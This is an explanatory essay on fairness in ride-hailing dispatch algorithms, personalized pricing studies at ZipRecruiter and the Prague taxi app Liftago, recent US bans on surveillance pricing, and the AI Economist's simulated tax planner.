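Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019), in *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, studied a month of 2016 records from a taxi app in a large Asian city, covering 1,462 drivers and 231,268 jobs. They checked the positions of the free cars and confirmed that the app always sent the nearest one. Work was scarce, and drivers were busy only about 20% of the time. The lower-earning half of the drivers received 28% of all income, the top fifth received 40%, and the bottom tenth earned almost nothing. Moving would probably not have helped the low earners, because the researchers found no link between a driver's location and the supply of jobs.

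Sühr and colleagues proposed judging fairness over weeks or months, so a single match can favour one driver as long as others catch up later. They considered two standards, equal total earnings and equal earnings per hour of availability. They then replayed the month under different rules, measuring each driver's earnings as the distance driven with passengers minus the distance to pickups. The table compares the results with those of the nearest-driver rule. It measures inequality with a generalized entropy index, which is zero when all drivers are equal.

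| Rule | Drivers' total earnings | Inequality of totals | Inequality per hour | Distance to pickups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest earner chooses first | −41.2% | −99.6% | −21.3% | +190.1% |
| Shortest total pickup distance | +1.0% | +1.6% | −1.2% | −4.6% |
| Equal totals | +0.3% | −13.1% | −6.6% | −1.3% |
| Equal hourly earnings | −2.7% | +135.4% | +444.1% | +12.8% |
| Equal hourly earnings and short pickups, weighted equally | +1.0% | −3.1% | −0.8% | −4.4% |

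Letting the lowest earner choose first almost eliminated inequality in total earnings, but drivers crossed the city to reach passengers, and the distance to pickups nearly tripled. Total earnings across all drivers fell by 41%, so an equal share was about 59% of the old mean. The poorer half had been earning about 56% of that mean, so they gained little on average. The lowest earners gained much more, while median earnings fell by 38%. Drivers who worked long hours also earned less per hour, because the rule equalized total earnings regardless of hours worked.

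The nearest-driver rule is easy to improve on because it gives each passenger the closest car without checking whether another passenger needs that car more. Compared with it, the milder rules can seem to reduce inequality with no drawbacks. Compared with the shortest-pickup rule, aiming for equal totals reduced inequality by a modest 14% or so, and the drawbacks were small, with drivers earning 0.7% less and pickups 3.4% longer.

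The attempt to equalize hourly earnings made them far more unequal. The program assigned trips to bring every driver up to the highest hourly rate any driver had reached. A driver could reach a very high rate in a few hours and then log off, leaving a target nobody else could match. Since one trip raises a newcomer's hourly average more than that of a driver who has worked for weeks, the program kept giving trips to newcomers. Drivers who had been available for more than about nine days earned almost nothing per hour. Sühr and colleagues suggest using the highest rate among the drivers who are currently free as the target instead.

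### Protecting the worst-off driver, or only narrowing the gap

Lesmana, Zhang and Bei (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in On-Demand Ridesourcing*, compared maximizing drivers' total earnings with maximizing the earnings of the worst-off driver (maximin). Their algorithm starts from the assignment with the highest total. If a driver's earnings, including those from earlier rounds, fall below a chosen minimum, the algorithm gives that driver their request from the maximin assignment. If another driver loses that request, that driver also moves to their maximin request, and so on until no two drivers have the same one.

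The designer chooses a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1, and the algorithm guarantees the worst-off driver at least that fraction of the best achievable minimum. It also guarantees a total of at least

2/(2 + λ) × (highest total − nΔ)

n is the number of drivers, and Δ is the largest difference in the value of the same request to two drivers, which arises because they are at different distances from the pickup. At λ = 1 the fraction is two-thirds, so fully protecting the worst-off driver could reduce total earnings by a third or slightly more. Lesmana and colleagues prove that no other algorithm can guarantee a better fraction.

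The losses were much smaller in their simulations, which used New York taxi trips from May 2013 and measured earnings in seconds of driving time. In the least favourable test of a single round, the worst-off driver's earnings rose from 51 to 328 seconds and the total fell by less than 6%. That total includes invented earnings from before the round, which no assignment could change, so the loss was a larger share of the earnings from new trips. The loss was negligible in simulations of a two-hour evening period with 2,000 cars.

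However, Lesmana and colleagues started each car in those two-hour simulations where it would have enough requests nearby, and they removed up to 4% of trips because their destinations would have left a driver stranded. Bad starting positions and trips to quiet areas are two of the main ways a driver can fall behind, so the simulations left out part of the problem.

Raman, Shah and Dickerson (2021), in *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*, got a less encouraging result for services in which several passengers share a car. They maximized drivers' total income minus a penalty for its variance, and tested this on a day of New York taxi requests from 2016. With 200 drivers, the spread of incomes narrowed because incomes fell at all levels, so a variance penalty can favor assignments that make drivers worse off and benefit nobody. None of their objectives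 paid the lowest earners more than they got when the program served as many requests as possible.

With 50 drivers, the variance penalty instead benefited some riders by increasing the share of requests served, both overall and in the worst-served neighbourhood. Raman and colleagues think this happened because drivers took shorter, cheaper trips, which left time for more of them. With 200 drivers, there were not enough short trips to produce the same effect.

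### Dispatch research in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems can adjust fairness more flexibly. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *RideSkill*, had a language model write the rules for scoring pairs before the system went into use. An optional step then multiplies each driver's scores by

exp(−ρz)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the driver's income exceeds the fleet's average, and ρ (rho) sets the strength of the adjustment. At ρ = 1, a driver one standard deviation below average has their scores multiplied by 2.7, and a driver one above has them multiplied by 0.37. Each driver's scores are centred on zero, so the multiplier strengthens a low earner's claim to the better trips within reach and weakens their claim to the worse ones. In simulations with Manhattan trips from April 2026, Zhao and colleagues found that the adjustment worked without much loss of overall performance,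 though they offer no theoretical guarantee. *HCRide* (2025) addresses a different pair of goals, fairness between passengers and the preferences of drivers.

Work on the platforms' own systems still concentrates on totals and averages. *GenMatch* (2026) tests a dispatch system in five cities outside China served by the Chinese company DiDi. It reports the share of requests answered, the share completed, the average pickup time and the total value of trips. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (2026) compares methods by the number of matches, their average quality and the average time to find one. All of these measures could improve while some drivers got less work.

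### Sharing the money instead of the trips

A platform can also keep the assignment with the highest total earnings and redistribute the money. Raman and colleagues propose that drivers keep a fixed fraction of their income and put the rest into a pool, which compensates those who earned less than they contributed to the group's income. They measure this contribution by the Shapley value, which is the amount a driver adds to the group's income, averaged over every order in which the drivers could have joined.

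In the paper's example, one rider will pay $10 and another $5. Driver 1 can serve only the first, driver 3 only the second, and driver 2 either. The Shapley values are $5.83 each for drivers 1 and 2 and $3.33 for driver 3. (The paper gives $5 for driver 1, an arithmetic error.) If drivers 1 and 2 get the trips, they earn $10 and $5. Pooling half of all earnings then yields $7.50, exactly enough to bring all three drivers to their Shapley values. Driver 3 receives $3.33 for being available, despite getting no trip.

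In the simulations, drivers who kept 90% of their income and doubled their contribution received about 80% more on average, so working harder still raised their income. The scheme leaves total income unchanged only if drivers behave as before, but a successful driver who dislikes paying into the pool could switch to another app.

Payments can also remove envy. Suppose driver A values trip 1 at 10 and trip 2 at 6, while driver B values them at 9 and 2. The total is 12 if A gets trip 1 and 15 if B does, so a system that maximizes the total gives trip 1 to B. A then has 6 and would rather have B's trip, worth 10 to A. A payment from B to A can fix this:

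| Payment from B to A | A has | B has | Who envies the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | A |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | A |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | Nobody |
| 3.5 | 9.5 | 5.5 | Nobody |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | B |

If B pays A an amount p, A has 6 + p and values B's share at 10 − p, so A stops envying B once p reaches 2. B has 9 − p and values A's share at 2 + p, so B starts to envy A when p exceeds 3.5. Any payment from 2 to 3.5 removes all envy and leaves the total at 15. A payment of 1.5 would make the two equally well off, but A would still prefer B's share.

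If A got trip 1 instead, no payment would remove envy. B would need at least 3.5 to stop envying A, but A would envy B if the payment were more than 2. When payments are possible, removing envy therefore requires the assignment with the highest total. Without payments, maximizing the total can conflict with removing envy. *Almost Envy-free Repeated Matching in Two-sided Markets* (2020) shows that a platform can maximize the total in every round and limit envy to the value of a single match, but only for a narrow class of preferences.

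### Prices that leave no envy between drivers in the same place

*Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ma, Fang and Parkes, 2018) uses fares in place of the payment from B to A. Its example is the end of a Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. Ten minutes before the game finishes, two drivers are at the stadium. A system that considers only current demand sends both away on cheap trips, just before many passengers appear who would pay far more. A driver who follows instructions gains at most 5 after costs, while one who refuses and waits gets 25. Drivers who know when to refuse trips therefore earn more than those who trust the app.

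Ma and colleagues instead plan over a whole period, such as the next half hour. Their mechanism maximizes the riders' total value minus the drivers' costs, and sets one price for each combination of origin, destination and departure time. The price must make up for the lost opportunity when a driver leaves the stadium before the final whistle, and for the poor prospects in a quiet suburb when a trip ends there. At these prices, every driver's assigned trips pay at least as well as any other route the driver could take. Drivers who start at the same place and time can take the same routes, so they gain the same amount. If a driver deviates from the plan, the mechanism calculates a new one.

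This result holds only under strong assumptions. The platform must know all supply and demand for the period in advance. Riders must want to leave at a fixed time or not at all. Drivers must have the same costs, have no preference about where they go, and be willing to work until the period ends.

Even then, incomes can be unequal. The guarantee covers only drivers who become available at the same place and time, and who are all already working or all yet to start. A driver who starts in a quiet suburb may earn much less than one who starts at the stadium. Equal gains can also be low. Several sets of prices would balance supply and demand, and the mechanism uses the set that is worst for drivers because that set makes following the app's instructions their best choice throughout. Riders who can't afford the fare don't count as envious, since at that price they would rather not travel.

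*Dynamic Car Dispatching and Pricing* (2022) first maximizes revenue minus drivers' costs, then separately divides the income among drivers so that none envies another.

Uber made a simpler change with a similar purpose when it stopped multiplying drivers' pay during a surge and began adding a mostly fixed amount per trip. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2021) provides the theory behind this change. A multiplier of 1.6 adds $3 to a $5 trip and $12 to a $20 trip, so drivers benefit from refusing short trips during a surge. Other drivers are then more likely to receive the refused requests. A fixed addition makes short trips more attractive and reduces what drivers can gain at one another's expense.

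### What trip records leave out

Replaying old trips is a good way to compare rules because each rule is tested on the same requests. A replay can reveal faults such as the failure to equalize hourly pay or much longer pickups for drivers. It is harder to tell from a replay how large the effects would be on a real platform.

Trip records usually contain only completed trips. Al-Chanati and Iyer had unusually detailed data from RideAustin, a non-profit platform, but could not see unmet requests or where drivers searched between trips. They also had to approximate the company's pricing and matching algorithms. Chicago's public records don't identify drivers, so *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) relies on guesses about which trips belonged to the same working day. The New York studies used taxi trips in place of ride-hailing requests, on the assumption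 that the two have similar patterns.

Simulated drivers also tend to accept whatever the program assigns. Real drivers can refuse, and some platforms now offer one request to several drivers at once and may give it to the first who accepts. A fairness rule would then control only who receives offers, and quick drivers could still take most of the trips. Over time, a rule that raised the lowest earnings might attract more drivers and leave less work for each, much as Uber's fare increases did. *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (2023) warns against applying its methods to real drivers without enough testing.

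Using drivers' own records, Binns and colleagues found that inequality between British Uber drivers increased after Uber introduced dynamic pricing. But pay and job allocation changed together, so the records can't show how much of the increase came from dispatch. A platform could find out by running two dispatch rules in comparable cities and measuring how earnings are spread as well as how quickly cars arrive.

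## Personal prices at ZipRecruiter and on a Prague taxi app

Under surge pricing, two people who request the same trip at the same moment see the same fare. Under personal pricing they may see different fares, because the seller uses data about each buyer to predict what that buyer would pay and sets the price accordingly. Campaigners and lawmakers often call this surveillance pricing, and several American states and cities have voted to ban it. Two studies estimate who gains and who loses, one using data from an American recruitment website and the other from a taxi app in Prague. In both, most buyers did better than under the most profitable uniform price, but buyers as a group did worse.

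### Six buyers and one seller

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) gives an example with six buyers who value a product at $1, $2 and so on up to $6. The product costs almost nothing to make. A seller limited to one price charges $4, sells to three buyers and earns $12. A price of $3 would bring in the same amount, but the seller would have to supply a fourth buyer. The buyers who value the product at $5 and $6 keep a surplus of $1 and $2. The three buyers who value it at less than $4 go without, although each values it at more than it costs to make.

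Suppose the seller learns only whether a buyer is in the bottom four or the top two. The most profitable prices are then $3 for the bottom group and $5 for the top group. The $4 buyer gains $1. The $3 buyer can now buy but gains nothing. The $5 and $6 buyers lose $1 each. Profit rises by $4, and the buyers' combined surplus falls by $1.

The effect depends on which buyers the seller's data can tell apart. In one of Dubé and Misra's cases, the seller can sort the six buyers into three groups: the $1 buyer, the $2 and $3 buyers, and the top three. All six then buy, nobody pays more than before, and their surplus rises. A seller who knew every buyer's exact valuation would charge each of them that amount, leaving them no surplus.

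| Groups the seller can distinguish | Prices | Profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 | $12 | $3 | $15 |
| Bottom four, top two | $3, $5 | $16 | $2 | $18 |
| $1 buyer, $2 and $3 buyers, top three | $1, $2, $4 | $17 | $4 | $21 |
| Every buyer | $1 to $6 | $21 | $0 | $21 |

In this example, the seller offers discounts when its data identify low-value buyers and raises prices when they identify the highest-value buyers. Which effect is larger in a real market depends on what the seller knows and how much buyers differ.

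### Random prices at ZipRecruiter

ZipRecruiter is a website that matches job seekers with employers. Job seekers use it for free and employers pay a monthly subscription. In 2015 the company let Dubé and Misra experiment with the price for small employers, who normally paid $99 a month. Most of these employers had fewer than 50 staff and wanted to fill one to three jobs.

The first experiment randomly assigned one of ten prices between $19 and $399 to each of 7,867 employers who reached the payment page for the first time. Doubling the price from $99 to $199 reduced the share who subscribed by only a quarter, from 24% to 18%. At $399, 11% still subscribed. Since serving an extra customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, it could raise its profit substantially by raising its price.

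Before seeing a price, each employer had answered questions about its location, the type of job, the benefits it offered its staff and so on. Dubé and Misra turned 12 of these answers into 133 yes-or-no facts and used them to predict the probability that an employer would subscribe:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bp)))

Here p is the price, a measures how attractive the service would be if it were free, and b, which is normally negative, measures how strongly the employer responds to price. Both a and b depend on the employer's answers. The estimation method, the LASSO, drops facts that add little to the prediction. To allow for uncertainty, Dubé and Misra repeated the estimation 100 times with different random weights on the employers. They then calculated the price with the highest expected profit from each employer.

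Suppose a is 0 for two employers, so each would have an even chance of subscribing if the service were free. If b is −0.01 for the first employer, the most profitable price is about $128. If b is −0.005 for the second, it is about $256. Halving b doubles the most profitable price, so a value of b close to zero leads to a very high price. The personal prices that Dubé and Misra calculated ranged from $126 to $6,292, although they had tested no price above $399.

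The model predicted that personal prices would earn 19% more than the most profitable uniform price, which was $327. ZipRecruiter's managers were unwilling to charge more than $499, partly because they feared annoying customers, and with that cap the predicted gain was 8%.

### Testing the model's prices

Researchers who study personal pricing rarely charge the prices they recommend. Dubé and Misra did, in a second experiment in autumn 2015 with about 5,300 new small employers. Each employer saw $99, $249 or a personal price of up to $499.

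| Price | Share who subscribed | Revenue per employer | Predicted revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $99 | 23% | $22.57 | $25.50 |
| $249 | 15% | $37.79 | $38.37 |
| Personal, up to $499 | 15% | $41.59 | $41.05 |

The predictions for the two new policies were very close to the actual results. Personal prices earned 10% more than the uniform price of $249, though a difference this large could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The experiment did not test the 19% figure, which compares uncapped personal prices with a uniform price of $327. That figure depends on the model being accurate at prices many times higher than any employer had seen.

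### Most employers pay less, but employers lose as a group

About 63% of the personal prices were below $327. Employers as a group still lost, because the other employers faced much higher prices. The amounts below are the model's averages over all employers who reached the payment page, including those who did not subscribe.

| Policy | ZipRecruiter's revenue | Employers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
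| Uniform price of $327 | $39.01 | $95.22 | $134.23 |
| Personal prices, no cap | $46.57 | $71.41 | $117.98 |
| Personal prices, up to $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 | $135.49 |

Without a cap, the employers' surplus fell by 25%. Less than a third of that loss went to ZipRecruiter, and nobody gained the rest. About 12% of employers subscribe under either policy, but they are not the same employers. The model estimates how employers with the same answers respond on average, not what each would pay. An employer that values the service at $900 leaves if its price is $1,000, while one that values it at $160 may subscribe because its price is $150. When the second replaces the first, the number of customers stays the same but the total surplus falls.

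The cap prevents most of this damage. It reduces the employers' loss to 2%, and the total is about 1% higher than under the uniform price. That gain would disappear if an employer's dollar counted more than about 1.65 times as much as ZipRecruiter's.

Whether an employer gains also depends on which standard price the personal price is compared with. All the personal prices were above the original price of $99, so every employer would lose compared with that. Soon after the first experiment, ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249, and it was still charging that in 2021. The median personal price was $277, so more than half of the employers would pay more than that standard price. Most employers would gain only compared with $327, a price ZipRecruiter did not adopt. Dubé and Misra use $327 as their main comparison because they expect a maturing company to find its most profitable price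 eventually.

Giving a seller less data can leave buyers worse off. Dubé and Misra sorted the employers' answers into six groups and calculated prices based on 62 combinations of those groups. Every combination left employers with between 13% and about 30% less surplus than the uniform price did. Some of the smaller combinations were worse for employers than using all six groups. For example, prices based only on staff benefits left them with almost $1 less surplus each than prices also based on company type and number of vacancies.

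### Counting small gains for more

Personal prices mostly helped employers who had been getting little surplus from ZipRecruiter and hurt those who had been getting a lot. Dubé and Misra therefore also ranked the policies by applying Atkinson's formula to the employers' surplus. The table shows how the resulting score changes when personal prices replace a uniform price, with γ again standing for inequality aversion.

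| Inequality aversion | No cap, compared with $327 | Up to $499, compared with $327 | Up to $499, compared with $249 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (the plain average) | −25.0% | −2.0% | −11.5% |
| γ = 1 | +1.2% | +16.9% | −1.3% |
| γ = 2 | +39.4% | +49.4% | +15.5% |

At γ = 1, an extra dollar for an employer with a $30 surplus counts ten times as much as one for an employer with a $300 surplus. This weighting reverses the ranking in the first comparison, where the two policies tie at γ = 0.94. Personal prices rank above the $249 price that ZipRecruiter chose only if inequality aversion is even stronger.

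These scores are hard to interpret as priority for the worse off. The formula was designed for people's whole incomes or welfare, but here it covers only what a company gains from one recruitment service. A company may gain little because it is struggling, or because it is rich and seldom hires. Its low willingness to pay may not mean that its owners or staff are poor. Dubé and Misra found that smaller companies and those hiring part-time staff were more likely to gain, while companies that offered generous benefits were more likely to lose. They suggest that a society could defend the change as fair if it gave more weight to small, disadvantaged firms. That defense would require evidence about the people behind the firms, which the registration questions didn't provide.

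Personal pricing is also not envy-free, because an employer charged $499 would rather pay the $126 charged to another. Dubé and Misra point out that only a uniform price avoids envy in this market, though it may leave more employers without the service.

### A taxi app where drivers bid

A seller's prices can also affect the people who supply the service. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) studies this using 1.9 million ride requests from Liftago, an app used by licensed taxi drivers in Prague. For each request, the app usually contacts four nearby drivers, who each bid a price. The rider sees each bid with the waiting time, car type and driver's rating, and can accept one or decline them all. Liftago takes 10% of the winning bid.

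These choices show how riders weigh money against time. Suppose one driver offers to come in four minutes for $9 and another in nine minutes for $8, and the cars are otherwise alike. A rider who picks the first pays $1 to save five minutes, or $12 an hour. Buchholz and colleagues followed riders over many requests to estimate how strongly each one responded to price and to waiting. On average, riders valued an hour at about $14. Those who cared little about price and a lot about waiting valued it at about $23, and those with the opposite preferences at about $5.

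A researcher can also use the bids to infer the least each driver would accept, which is the driver's cost, including whatever the driver gives up by taking the trip. This assumes that drivers bid to maximize their expected profit, given that a higher bid earns more if the rider chooses it but is less likely to win. The average winning bid was $9.63, and the average cost to the winner was $6.47.

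Buchholz and colleagues then simulated what would happen if Liftago replaced the auction with prices of its own for the busiest route in the city between 7 p.m. and midnight. In the simulations, Liftago sets the rider's fare and the driver's pay separately to maximize its profit, but it must pay drivers enough to make them willing to take the trip.

| | Auction with 10% fee | Platform price, not personal | Personal price |
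|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that lead to a ride | 62.6% | 47.1% | 50.5% |
| Average fare | $6.18 | $6.63 | $6.57 |
| Liftago's profit | $0.42m | $1.17m | $1.26m |
| Drivers' profit | $1.09m | $0.26m | $0.29m |
| Riders' surplus | $1.11m | $0.74m | $0.72m |
| Total | $2.62m | $2.17m | $2.28m |

Buchholz and colleagues call the middle policy uniform pricing because its fares don't depend on the individual rider's preferences, though they still vary with the drivers' costs.

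### Market power did more harm than data

Most of the harm to riders and drivers came from the first change, when Liftago replaced the auction with prices it set itself. Riders' surplus fell by a third and drivers' profit by 76%, while Liftago's profit nearly tripled. Total surplus fell by 17%, mainly because higher fares led many riders to decline trips worth more to them than the trips cost drivers. Liftago needed no personal data for this. In the auction, a driver who asks for too much loses the trip to another driver, and Liftago gets only its 10%. Once Liftago sets both prices, it can charge riders more, pay drivers less and keep the difference.

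Personal prices then reduced riders' surplus by another 2%. About 96% of riders' total loss compared with the auction came from Liftago's control of prices, and 4% came from its use of data about riders. Buchholz and colleagues therefore blame market power more than data. They suggest that Liftago may have kept its fee low to attract users and increase its market share. Castillo similarly concluded that Uber was not maximizing its current profit in Houston.

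Personal pricing left riders slightly worse off on average, but 62.5% of them were better off than under the platform's other prices. Surplus nearly tripled for the riders most sensitive to both price and waiting, because Liftago lowered their fares enough to make many more trips worthwhile. It fell by half for the least sensitive riders. Drivers' profit rose by 13%, partly because more requests led to rides. Total surplus rose by 5%, which recovered about a quarter of the loss caused by Liftago's control of prices, although riders as a group got none of that gain.

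The drivers' 76% loss is a fall in how much their earnings on the app exceed the least they would accept, not a 76% fall in income. Most of their work came from elsewhere, and on a typical day each driver spent only about an hour on Liftago trips, so they could turn down poor offers more easily than a driver who depends on one app.

Liftago could also have raised its profit without personal data by charging more for cars that arrive sooner. Uber and Lyft already offer riders this kind of choice. In the simulations, it increased Liftago's profit by 0.7% and riders' surplus by 1.7% compared with the platform price that ignored waiting times, but drivers' profit fell by about 4%. It was much less profitable than full personal pricing because it can't distinguish between riders who are equally impatient and differ only in how much they mind a high price.

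Neither study includes a rival that responds to the new prices. With competition, riders and employers who face high prices might find a cheaper alternative, and companies might use personal data to offer discounts to each other's customers. Dubé and Misra note that personal pricing could make competition more or less intense. They also warn that customers might resent personal pricing, or learn which answers lead to a lower price.

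### How common personal pricing is

Personal pricing is hard to detect because shoppers normally see only their own price. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst interviewed in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), thinks it is not widespread among mainstream retailers but is becoming more common as AI makes it easier. He distinguishes it from dynamic pricing, in which prices change over time but are the same for everyone at any moment.

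In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published preliminary findings about companies that help retailers set prices. The agency found that grocers, clothing companies and others used these firms to tailor online prices (Durbin, 2026, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*). The data included shoppers' locations, browsing histories and how long they left items in an online basket.

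Several well-known cases of personal pricing use only the shopper's location. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes a television that cost $499 on Target's app inside a shop and $599 in the car park. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports the opposite pattern, with lower prices in the car park, in a Californian lawsuit that Target settled for $5 million in 2022. It also mentions a journalist who found that hotel websites charged people in San Francisco more than people in Phoenix for the same rooms in New York. These cases show that prices can depend on who is looking, but pricing by location is much cruder than calculating a price from 133 facts.

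The New York City Council cited a whistleblower at a large ride-hailing company who said that its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way to get home. *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (Durbin, 2026) quotes Delta, JetBlue and Instacart denying that they use such methods, and Walmart's chief executive saying that the company does not set prices by income, shopping history or willingness to pay.

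Better evidence may come from an inquiry the FTC (2026) announced on 28 October. The agency ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices: the airlines Delta, United and JetBlue, the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, the delivery companies DoorDash and Instacart, and the retailers Target and Walmart. It also wants to know whether some of them use personal data, such as which offers a driver has accepted before, to set workers' pay. Personal pay is the counterpart of personal pricing, since a company that can predict the least a driver will accept can offer exactly that. The companies have 45 days from receiving the orders to reply (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). The inquiry is a market study and does not accuse any of them of breaking the law.

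### Bans and disclosure rules

Some American cities have already moved to ban personal prices. Seattle enacted a ban in October 2026, and the New York City Council passed its own on 12 November by 44 votes to 5. The New York bill covers prices online and in shops, and allows fines of up to $1,000 per violation. It exempts "bona fide discounts and rewards that are legitimate and transparent", including loyalty programmes, two-for-one offers, and discounts for students and veterans.

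New York's legislature had already passed a similar bill in June, with some exceptions. Campbell (2026), in *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*, reports that the bill does not ban digital price tags, which let a shop change its shelf prices quickly. Smalley says New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland already have bans.

| Place | Status of the ban |
|---|---|
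| New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland | Law by November 2026 |
| Seattle | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Awaiting the mayor's signature on 17 November 2026 |
| New York State | Awaiting the governor's signature on 13 November 2026 |

Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the city bill. The state bill's passage into law was less certain, because Governor Kathy Hochul had left it unsigned for months. Supporters feared that she could also use a New York procedure that lets a governor weaken a bill after the legislature passes it.

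The FTC proposed a milder approach in August 2026. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that the agency lacks the authority to ban personal pricing in all circumstances. Its draft policy statement would instead have businesses disclose that a price is personal, and what it is based on, where consumers reasonably expect the price not to depend on their personal data. Businesses that didn't would risk a charge of unfair or deceptive conduct, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026). The agency voted 2–0 for the proposal and accepted comments until 25 September, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026).

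The Center for American Progress's *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* argues that disclosure is not enough and that the FTC should limit how businesses use the data. Disclosure could still change prices. At ZipRecruiter, employers could not easily find out what others were paying. If they learned from a notice that their answers affected the price, those quoted $499 might go elsewhere, complain or change their answers.

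### Who would gain from a single price

Supporters of the bans argue that personal pricing takes advantage of shoppers. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, called it an "insidious and predatory corporate practice" that makes life less affordable. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Smalley that shoppers lose the advantage of anonymity when a seller sets its price. The six-buyer example supports this, because a seller who doesn't know who values the product most has to leave some buyers with a surplus. EPIC, a privacy group, testified for the city bill and urged the mayor to sign it, according to its *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*.

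Uber was among the companies that argued against the city bill (Tissera, 2026, *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council*). Dubé and Misra don't claim that personal pricing improves welfare in general, but they warn that laws which treat it as harmful in itself may hurt some of the people they are meant to protect. Most buyers in both studies are better off with personal prices than with the company's most profitable uniform price, contrary to Mamdani's claim that when companies use your data to set prices, "you only stand to lose".

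The table below shows the estimated effects of a ban that forced such a company to switch to that price. The ZipRecruiter column assumes its personal prices had been capped at $499.

| | ZipRecruiter | Liftago |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who would lose | 63% | 62.5% |
| Surplus of all buyers | +2% | +2% |
| Company's profit | −8% | −7% |
| Drivers' profit | – | −12% |

A ban on personal prices would benefit the buyers who respond least to price. Some are rich, but others have no alternative. A passenger whose phone is about to die may accept a high fare out of need, and an algorithm that predicts only willingness to pay will treat that passenger like a wealthy one. The buyers who would lose their discounts may be poor, or may just have little interest in the product. Neither study measured gains and losses by income. A survey of Liftago's users suggests that they earned more than the average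 worker in Prague, and ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses, so neither result shows what would happen to poor households buying groceries.

The effect of the rules also depends on how officials interpret the exemptions. A company can describe the same prices as increases for some people or discounts for others. ZipRecruiter, for example, could have advertised a standard price of $499 and given most employers a personal discount, without changing what anyone paid. It is easy to tell a published discount for all students from personal pricing of this kind, but harder when a loyalty programme calculates a different offer for each member. If New York City counted such offers as legitimate discounts, a company could keep most of its personal prices. Otherwise, some shoppers would lose offers they now receive.

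A ban on using personal data would also leave companies free to raise the price for everyone. It would not have prevented ZipRecruiter from raising its standard price from $99 to $249. And it would not stop an app like Liftago from replacing an auction with its own prices, the change that caused nearly all of the riders' losses in the simulation.

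## The AI Economist: tax rates learned in a simulated economy

An income tax takes money from people who earn more and can pass it to people who earn less, so a government that sets one has to decide how much a gain to one group is worth against a loss to another. High rates raise revenue, but they can also reduce how much there is to share, because people keep less of each extra dollar and some respond by working less. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, built a simulated economy to look for the best compromise. Simulated workers learn to earn money while another program, the planner, learns which tax rates give the group the highest score. They found that a higher rate on the top earner can lower the incomes of workers who never earn enough to pay it.

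### The Saez formula

The planner's main rival is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the marginal tax rate, meaning the rate on the next dollar a person earns, that maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utility. At a given income, the rate is

τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the value to society of an extra dollar for people above that income, relative to an extra dollar for the average person. The elasticity e is the percentage by which people's income rises if they keep 1% more of each extra dollar. The number a is high when many people earn close to the given income and few earn more. A tax at that point discourages a lot of work and collects little from people further up. The table shows the best rate when a is 2.

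| G | e | Best marginal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 29% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 29% |
| 1 | any | 0% |

If a dollar counts the same whoever receives it, G is 1 and the formula gives no reason to redistribute. Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, later proposed a more general test. Under this test, a tax system is optimal if no small reform that keeps the budget balanced can increase the weighted sum of people's gains and losses.

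The 2001 formula treats each person's earnings as independent of everyone else's. Zheng and colleagues wanted to know what happens when people trade with one another.

### An economy of gatherers and builders

The simulated workers live on a grid, where they collect wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. Each house uses one unit of each material and earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's fixed skill level. Every action takes effort. The less skilled workers learn to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled learn to buy them and build, although no one assigns these jobs.

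Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate, from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, for each of seven fixed income brackets. It can see what the workers own and earn but not how skilled they are. At the end of the year, it collects the tax and divides the revenue equally among the workers. If the average worker pays 35 coins, everyone gets 35 back, so someone who paid 60 loses 25 overall and someone who paid 10 gains 25.

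A worker's utility is

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

C is the worker's coins, L is the worker's total effort so far, and η (eta) sets how fast the value of extra coins falls as the worker gets more of them. At η = ½, another 21 coins add 2 units of utility for a worker with 100 coins and about 1 for a worker with 400. The curve has the same shape as Atkinson's, but here it describes only the utility a worker gets from coins.

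The workers and the planner use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned high numerical rewards. A worker's reward is the change in its own utility, and the planner's is the change in the score for the whole group. Neither side has a fixed target, because new tax rates change which work pays best and the workers' response changes which rates are best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a standard proof that such learning will settle down assumes a stable environment, an assumption that fails when several learners adapt at once.

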